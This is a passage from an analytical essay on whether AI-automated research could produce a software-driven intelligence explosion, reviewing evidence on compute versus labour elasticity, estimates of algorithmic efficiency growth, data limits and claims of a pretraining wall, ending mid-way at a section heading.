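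Past growth is also evidence against a very low elasticity. The formula is symmetric, so if extra labour soon becomes useless without more compute, the reverse is also true. Training compute has grown by 4x to 5x a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, while the staff of leading companies has recently grown by only 2x to 3x a year. If the elasticity were 0.5, companies would by now have far more chips than their staff could use, yet they keep buying more. The argument is much weaker if the scarce input is large experiments rather than raw compute, because training runs have grown along with the supply of chips.

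Davidson responds to that version by arguing that small experiments may be enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this on 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 models or in DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made half of them with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

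That is good evidence that a shortage of chips would not stop research altogether. But counting improvements gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major advance, and among the improvements that needed substantial compute, the compute required doubled every year. A company with a fixed supply of chips would fall further and further behind those requirements. Epoch AI makes a similar point about DeepSeek, which has produced influential methods with less compute than its American rivals, although testing whether a method works at scale still takes a lot of compute. Small tests would also miss any method that helps only in large runs.

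Davidson adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Algorithmic progress did not slow, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero, but a leading company could have maintained its own number of large experiments by raising its budget every year. The trend has also reversed at least once, when OpenAI did not repeat for GPT-5 the increase in training compute of about 100-fold that it had made with each earlier generation of GPT. Epoch AI notes that this left OpenAI with more compute relative to the size of its training runs.

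AI could also choose experiments better and stop failing ones early. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that replacing every researcher at a company with one as good as its best would make progress six times as fast. If they are right, the maximum speedup must be well above 6x, because superhuman researchers would presumably do better still. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and in Anthropic's test of research judgement, today's models seldom improved on researchers who had chosen well. Even a perfectly chosen experiment takes time to run, and Epoch AI notes a separate limit on how much research can usefully run in parallel.

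Davidson's most important reply is that experiments need less compute as the loop runs. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. They can also run more AI researchers, so both inputs grow together. If both double whenever efficiency doubles, research effort doubles too, whatever the elasticity, and the loop again needs only r above 1.

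Efficiency gains do not let a company run more experiments if those experiments have to stay close to the frontier in scale. A company that uses a 2x gain to train a model with twice the effective compute also needs experiments twice as large, so it can run no more of them than before. It could run more by holding its best model at a fixed level for a while and using the saved compute for research, but it would have to delay releasing a stronger model while its competitors did not.

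The two inputs may also improve at different speeds. AI researchers mostly use inference, which means running a finished model, while many experiments involve training a new one. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously achieved several gains in inference efficiency. Such gains reduce the compute needed for AI labour without necessarily reducing the compute needed for a training experiment. If σ is below 1, the input that improves more slowly limits overall progress.

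Davidson concludes that σ is probably between about 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore matter little until AI labour had grown by several factors of ten. This looks optimistic under the formula. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort 32x if σ is 1 but only about 10x if it is 0.83. Even 10x is a very large speed-up, but the threefold difference matters. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. By that estimate, sceptics of an explosion that large are probably right.

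### Experiments that could settle the question

Growth theory can't provide the missing number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves it out of the model. Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of the existing data would also add little, and they propose experiments instead.

In one experiment, a company would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovered. Random assignment would separate the effect of compute from the tendency of good teams to attract more of it. Another experiment would take methods that worked in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If most of the gains survived, researchers could rely on small runs. A third would measure how much software progress comes from better training data and how much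 from better algorithms, since Ho and Whitfill think an explosion is less likely if most of that progress comes from data.

The scaling test of whether small experiments predict the results of the largest training runs requires runs of that size, which only a few companies could afford. The budget experiment is cheaper, but it would measure the effect of compute only over the range of budgets tested.

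Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well as compute, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

Such a survey would help establish the weights of labour and compute, but doubling labour is too small a change to reveal the elasticity, σ. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, 41 per cent if it is 1 and 46 per cent if it is 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Asking about ten times the labour would separate the cases much better, because research effort would rise to 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times its original level, but few managers have experienced anything like that increase.

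### Whether more money would relieve the shortage

Revenue has grown fast enough for the money loop to pay for many more experiments. Todd puts the combined revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in early 2026. Anthropic drove most of the increase, but its annualised growth slowed from 81x in the first quarter of 2026 to about 4.4x in the third.

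The supply of chips has grown more slowly. The world's AI computing capacity rises about 3.3x a year, according to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. When spending grows faster than supply, prices rise. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose 30 per cent in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30 per cent a year, so part of the new revenue went to higher prices for the same compute.

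The leading companies' compute can grow faster than the world's total AI compute for a time if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute increased about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Yet Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that the five developers with the most compute were together probably using less than half. That left plenty to take from other users, but a group with nearly half the supply can only about double its share, and after that its compute can grow no faster than the world's.

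Compute growth of 3.3x a year is about 10 per cent a month. If AI automated research and the software loop began doubling efficiency every month or two, new chips would arrive too slowly to make much difference in the first year, but they would matter a great deal over several years. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to compute, so it too would rise 3.3x a year. Progress could then be very fast, but chip production would limit its pace. A large one-off increase in training compute is a rival explanation for Anthropic's recent pace.

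More chips help least if research depends on near-frontier experiments. A company that triples both its compute and the size of its largest training run can do no more of these experiments than before. To do more, it would have to increase its research compute faster than the size of its training runs, as OpenAI did around GPT-5.

Electricity may be harder to scale up than funding. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Newer chips do more work per watt, so its computing power grew faster than its power use. But if its power use kept tripling every year, it would reach about 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, as much as 40 million homes use.

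Each new site also needs the consent of people who live nearby. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over the last three years totaled $85 billion, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Construction has continued despite these losses, but a company that needs its compute to triple every year can tolerate little delay.

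## What the record of training efficiency shows

Companies do not publish how much more efficient their training has become, so outside researchers infer it from the models by measuring how far capability has risen beyond what extra compute would explain. Cunningham and colleagues relied on an estimate of this kind, in which efficiency triples every year, when they put the return to research at about 1. For a loop on fixed chips, the source of that growth matters as much as its speed, because AI researchers could keep producing new ideas without more chips but could not sustain gains that came from training ever larger models.

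### Inferring efficiency from what compute can't explain

Economists measure productivity by taking the growth in a country's output and subtracting the part that extra workers and machines account for. They call what remains the residual and credit it to better technology. The simplest version for AI is:

capability = training efficiency × training compute

On the scale used here, capability rises in proportion to compute when methods stay the same. If capability rises 12-fold while compute rises fourfold, the residual, meaning the gain that added compute doesn't explain, is threefold.

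Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this reasoning to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

loss = E + a ÷ N^x + b ÷ D^y

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model could remove. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues allowed each parameter and each piece of text to count for more each year, and estimated the rate that best fitted the record. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7x a year, which later work rounds to 3x. Growth in compute contributed more to the models' improvement than better methods did.

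A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reach it, and see how fast the compute they needed fell. With few models to compare, this can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. The result also depends on the level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months for models with 60 per cent accuracy and every 0.7 months for models with 88 per cent.

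### Estimates from 3x to 20x a year

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 paper, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for Epoch AI. The review covers 2025 estimates by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, as well as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives Ho's own best guess for training as a whole.

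| Estimate | Training covered | Efficiency growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | Mostly pretraining | 10x | 2x to 400x |
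| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are statistical confidence intervals and others are an author's judgement or the spread between models. The range for Ho and colleagues is wider here than in their paper because Ho recalculated it with newer data.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining and measured how well models predict text. Later work mostly uses benchmark scores, which also rise with post-training. For example, training models to reason at length before answering gave a one-time gain equivalent to roughly 10x more compute on some science and mathematics tests. Companies have published little about how much compute post-training uses, so the later estimates may include some of its benefits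 without counting all of that compute. A company can also tune a model to do well on benchmarks without improving it as much at real work.

Lower estimates remain plausible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far above GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after about the same amount of training compute. That comparison implies that training efficiency improves 2x to 5x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study.

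### When companies choose their compute

In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In practice, developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need to reach a given capability, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026).

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains that the residual can be distorted because companies decide how much to spend on training after seeing how good their methods are. If a developer with excellent methods can lead the market with a modest training run, while a rival makes up for poor methods with a huge one, compute will seem to help less than it does and the residual will be too large. If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, the residual will be too small. In Whitfill's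 simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year appeared as 93 per cent when better methods went with smaller datasets, and as 16.5 per cent when they went with larger ones.

One comparison suggests that the published figure, a tripling every year, is too high. The exponent linking loss to the amount of data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit to the historical record. If selection explains the whole difference, they overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and the corrected figure is about 13 per cent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the experiments and the historical record differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

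### Adding up the known inventions

If training efficiency grew 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain such a gain, because the two models have so much in common.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, checked whether the known inventions add up to the 22,000x efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 estimate. They trained a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. In tests called ablations, they then swapped one component at a time for an older or different version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

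Most components mattered little. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67x, and a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44x. A newer activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17x. Changing how the size of the parameter adjustments varies during training made less than 5 per cent difference.

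The gains measured separately also did not multiply when combined. Multiplying the separate gains from four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 predicted a 3.55x gain, but together they gave only 1.33x. Moving from an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer gave 7.9x, compared with a predicted 21.7x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in a Model T, so swapping parts one by one exaggerates what each new part contributed. A company that tests its compute multipliers separately and multiplies the results, as in Tom Brown's example for investors, could overstate its progress in the same way.

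Some inventions were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. They allowed 3x for better datasets, 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into pieces, and 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. That brings the total to about 76x. The claimed 22,000x is about 290 times larger.

### Gains that grow with compute

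Most of the gap closes if some inventions save more compute at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and compared how quickly their loss fell as compute grew. The Transformer needed 7.9x less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29x less to reach a lower one. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. By contrast, a modern Transformer and one with 2017-era components improved with compute at almost the same rate.

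The other scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide compute between network size and training text. Developers who followed Kaplan scaling, a rule published in 2020, trained networks that were too large for their data. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule, corrected this and saves more compute in very large runs.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023:

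| Source of improvement | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x |
| Everything else in the calculation | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The total is nearly 12 doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of them. This is short of 22,000x by a factor of about 6.5, and better data, smaller inventions or errors in the extrapolation might explain the gap. At a fixed and very small scale, the total gain over the same period could be only about 20x. That is less than the roughly 32x gain from ten years of Moore's law, the historical trend of improvement in computer chips.

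The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline architecture. In a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers.

The exact numbers are very uncertain because the models had at most 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. If the difference between the two fitted exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves held to the loss measured at small scale. Across that range, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. The historical data can't settle the question either, because the versions of their formula that Ho and colleagues tried with changing exponents fitted nearly as well as the one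 they chose.

Other work also suggests that some algorithmic gains depend on scale. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) reports that three improvements that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5x on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, compared with published estimates of 10x to 50x for the Transformer at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the pattern, because they treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2x gain, while two other studies found gains of 7x and 20x that grew with compute.

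### When better methods stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger for a loop on fixed chips with an extreme model. Let A stand for the quality of training methods and T for training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them. The figures below are an example.

| Compute (T) | Methods (A) | Capability | Measured efficiency (capability ÷ T) |
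|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 200 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 160,000 | 400 |

With compute fixed at 100, improving the methods from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. When compute later rises to 400, measured efficiency quadruples even though nobody has invented anything. A residual calculated from these figures would credit researchers with two doublings that came from chips. A laboratory that automated its research but stopped buying chips would get no further doublings.

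In this case the historical record exaggerates the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues take the Gundlach results to mean that training efficiency grows about 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. If research effort triples every year, efficiency growth of 1.5x a year implies a return of about 0.37, compared with 1 for growth of 3x. With a return that low, a fully automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would slow down quickly.

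Cunningham and colleagues also give the reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed budget, and they couldn't have tested methods that need scale without enough compute. If chips stopped getting more plentiful, human or AI researchers would redirect their efforts, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. The past rate of progress at fixed compute would then be too pessimistic a guide, though nobody has shown how much faster a redirected effort would go.

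Forethought adds that larger compute budgets may open up groups of methods that nobody has explored. A company that stopped buying chips today would still have far more compute than anyone had when the Transformer appeared in 2017, and it might find many methods that help at its present scale but didn't at earlier ones. They could also be easier to find than methods were on small machines, since a 100x advantage is easy to notice even if the first version is badly made. But a company can't know in advance how many such methods exist, and the record contains only two large examples.

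Small experiments are also less reliable when a method's benefit depends on scale. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mostly on small models where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only later. Small experiments can hide failures too. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. An automated laboratory would need enough compute to catch both kinds of error.

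### How much of the gain is better data

The gains that compute doesn't explain also include any from better training data, so Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for them. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, have AI write training text, and choose material close to the tasks they want a model to perform. They also buy data. Ho's Epoch AI review reports that Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

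Patel and Han (2026) tested the argument directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on different combinations of publicly available training recipes and datasets from successive years between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget they used, the newest data reduced the compute needed by 12x and the newest recipe reduced it by 3.7x.

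Together the two changes gave about 1.57x a year, or 15x over the six years, well below the 44x from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because they add up in benchmark scores, but the savings in compute overlap considerably. The yearly figure is about half the usual 3x. Patel and Han attribute the difference to the small size of their models, their choice of recipes, datasets and tests, and the techniques they left out. Their experiment can't show how much recipes matter in large runs, where many improvements keep training stable or make it possible.

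Better training data could help a research loop keep making progress with a fixed supply of chips. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, points out that many past improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. Ho thinks better data explains the most recent progress more easily than scale-dependent methods do, because capabilities rose in the year before the February 2026 review without much growth in training compute. If so, that year is some evidence that progress can continue on a fixed compute budget.

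The gains from better data are also limited. The datasets that Patel and Han compared are mostly different selections from the same collection of web pages, which more careful selection can improve only so far, and the supply of new text is finite. Filtering may also help large models less than small ones, because large models can absorb useful and useless text together. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) nevertheless concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

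Distillation trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capability of Google's BERT model for about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. As Ho notes, distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it does not let a company reach a new level of capability with the compute it has. Part of the measured growth in efficiency may therefore not help build a better frontier model. Distillation still helps the research loop by making AI systems that do research cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the cost of running open models of a fixed quality falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

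### A breakdown by source

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes that fall in running costs mostly to distillation, and divides progress in language models into five categories:

- Changes to the core learning method have probably given less than 10x since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. That is about 30 per cent a year.
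- Techniques for handling long texts seem very important, but Byrnes could not put a number on them.
- Optimisations for particular chips and training set-ups can give large savings, but only up to a ceiling.
- Better data, including distillation, raises performance by an unknown amount.
- Some changes, such as long reasoning, the use of tools and the ability to handle images, give models new abilities that a compute multiplier describes poorly.

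Byrnes checked this account against nanochat, a small open training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training a nanochat model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning methods, 2.5x from optimisation and 8x from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100x in seven years, or about 1.9x a year. The split is a guess, and Byrnes has never trained a language model. The project also reproduces an old, small model, so it can't show gains that appear only at the frontier.

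Figures from inside the companies are higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and falls to 40 per cent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60 per cent, they may record a 1.5x compute multiplier. But utilisation has only returned to its original level, so multiplying that 1.5x by the growth in chips would overstate effective compute. Amodei's figure may instead be higher because he includes data improvements or knows of methods that Anthropic has not published.

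A loop running on a fixed set of chips would not include the optimisation work that comes with each larger cluster, but that work mostly prevents efficiency losses. The engineers, or the AI systems that replace them, could spend their time improving one stable set-up. Byrnes thinks this might still yield about a 3x gain many months after the first easy savings, and that the gains would then run out. To keep accelerating after that, the loop would need better data or new learning methods.

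Ho sees two corrections to earlier forecasts, one making a software-driven explosion more likely and the other less. Efficiency growth of 10x a year implies a higher return to research than 3x does, but part of that growth came from chips, because some of the methods depend on scale. On balance, Ho now considers such an explosion possible but less likely than before the review, and gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year once AI automates research. That is towards the lower end of Davidson's range for the same gain.

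## Whether pretraining has hit a wall

Gains in training efficiency feed the research loop only if more effective compute still produces a better model. Since late 2024 some researchers and journalists have argued that pretraining no longer does this well enough to be worth the cost. The phrase "pretraining wall" covers three separate claims:

- Loss no longer falls as much as earlier results predict when developers add compute.
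- Loss still falls as predicted, but the lower loss adds little useful ability.
- Developers will run out of text to train on, or of money for larger runs.

The claim that pretraining loss has stopped falling as predicted and the claim that larger runs are no longer worth the money need separate evidence. A company could see its model's loss fall exactly as predicted and still decide that the next training run would cost more than it would earn.

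### Diminishing returns without a wall

Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 rule for dividing compute between network size and training text, comes with a formula for loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) after training more than 400 models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is again the number of parameters, and D measures the text in tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model splits it. The constant 1.69 is the floor, set by the unpredictability of the text itself. Training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a chip's arithmetic. For any compute budget, some combination of N and D gives the lowest loss:

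| Training compute (FLOP) | Best network size (parameters) | Text needed (tokens) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 5 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.139 |
| 10²³ | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.005 |
| 10²⁶ | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 1.799 |
| 10²⁷ | 935 billion | 178 trillion | 1.767 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor. Larger runs have less of this loss left to remove, so the same increase lowers the loss by 0.134 in a small run but only 0.032 in a run that uses ten thousand times as much compute. The returns diminish along the curve but never reach zero. A wall in the sense of the first claim would mean that a large run ended at a clearly higher loss than the formula predicts.

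A fall of 0.032 could reflect a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether a mathematical argument is right, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 1 to 50 per cent. The average loss falls by only 0.004. A drop of 0.032 could contain eight improvements of that size, or it could consist of slightly better guesses about punctuation. The formula gives only the average, so the second claim needs evidence about ability as well as loss.

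The constants are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published values fit the original data poorly. With the corrected values, ten times the compute reduces the loss above the floor by about a third, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 50 trillion tokens instead of 178 trillion.

### The case for a wall in 2024 and 2025

The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees said it wasn't reliably better at coding. Days later Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed its largest Claude 3.5 model. These reports relied on anonymous staff and didn't say whether loss was higher than predicted or the models had disappointed people even though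 loss was as predicted.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that month that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining "as we know it" would end, because compute was growing while "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel. This argument was about the limited supply of text and did not depend on the scaling curve failing.

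OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy estimated that each 0.5 increase in the GPT version number represented about ten times more pretraining compute, and said everything was a little better than in GPT-4. OpenAI charged 30 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its API within five months. Smaller models that reasoned at length before answering beat it on mathematics and science tests. In a video that April, members of the GPT-4.5 team said that data had begun to limit them more than compute.

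*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the data limit. It put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The date depends heavily on how much text a training run needs. A single run would use the whole stock at about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the published Chinchilla constants, or at about 15 times that much compute under the corrected ones. Companies that train small models on unusually large amounts of text, because small models are cheaper to run, would reach the limit sooner.

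### Training on limited text

Developers can respond to a shortage of text by using the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly repeated text loses its value:

effective text = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

Training on the same text four times is worth about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.6 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. Repetition could therefore raise the limit on training data roughly tenfold, but it would take much more compute for each unique token.

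*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examined how much models could learn from a fixed dataset if compute were unlimited. With 200 million tokens, making more passes over the data and enlarging the network eventually made models worse at predicting new text, because they memorised their training text. Penalising large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual prevented this. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. Extrapolated to unlimited compute, the combined method reached a loss that the baseline would have needed about five times as much text to match. Distilling the group of models into a single model an eighth of the size retained 83 per cent of the gain from averaging.

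The improvement came entirely from pretraining, and a research loop could use this kind of improvement because it substitutes spare compute for text. But 200 million tokens is less than a millionth of the estimated stock of text, so the fivefold saving at frontier scale is a prediction from scaling curves.

AI can also write training text. In the *Kimi K2* report (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, a model trained once on each of ten rewordings of a set of documents scored about 29 per cent on a factual quiz, against about 24 per cent for one trained ten times on the originals. But Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each model on the output of the last and found that later models lost the rarer features of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, avoided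 the collapse by adding synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it, which is closer to what companies do.

Better data selection also helps. In small-scale tests by Patel and Han, newer datasets saved about three times as much compute as newer training recipes. The supply of text is still limited, but an estimate of when it will run out is too early if it counts only unique human tokens.

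### Gemini 3 and Claude Mythos

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, a year after the reports of a plateau. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, attributed its gains to better pretraining and post-training, and said the pretraining jump from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Google published neither the loss nor the compute of either model, so outsiders could not tell how much of the jump came from scale, data or new methods. Sebastian Borgeaud, who helped lead the pretraining, said around the same time that the field was entering a period of limited data. Gemini 3 is therefore evidence that a company could still improve pretraining under that limit, but the evidence comes from the company that sells the model.

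Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Read by eye, Anthropic's chart in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows Mythos about eight points above Opus 4.6 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A gain that size had previously taken about six months. Leaked material described Mythos as the first of a new tier of models larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining and had used around 10²⁷ FLOP.

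Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time, but it withheld the details. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, returned to the earlier trend. That would be expected if the gain depended on the larger network, but Anthropic may also have finished Opus 4.7 before it could apply the new methods.

Later disclosures count against an explanation based on sheer scale. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's disclosures. Mythos Preview may be an exception, since the statement covers only most of the models. But if frontier models generally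 need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, money is not yet what limits pretraining, because Anthropic could afford much larger runs.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge pretraining from finished products, which mix the effects of pretraining and post-training. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict text well, and that later methods mainly harness that intelligence.

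To calculate a model's loss, an engineer gives the model text it has not trained on and records the probability it assigned to each token that came next. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

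A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI used part of its own codebase, which is far more predictable than web pages, so its figures are well below the Chinchilla floor of 1.69. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month reached 0.732. The perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from 2.7 to 2.1 in about four years.

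Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company cross a limit only after reaching an agreed milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. Loss summarizes broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a maximum score as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which could give them early warning of new abilities. Pachocki linked a loss of about 0.76 to OpenAI's first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

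### The 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's loss

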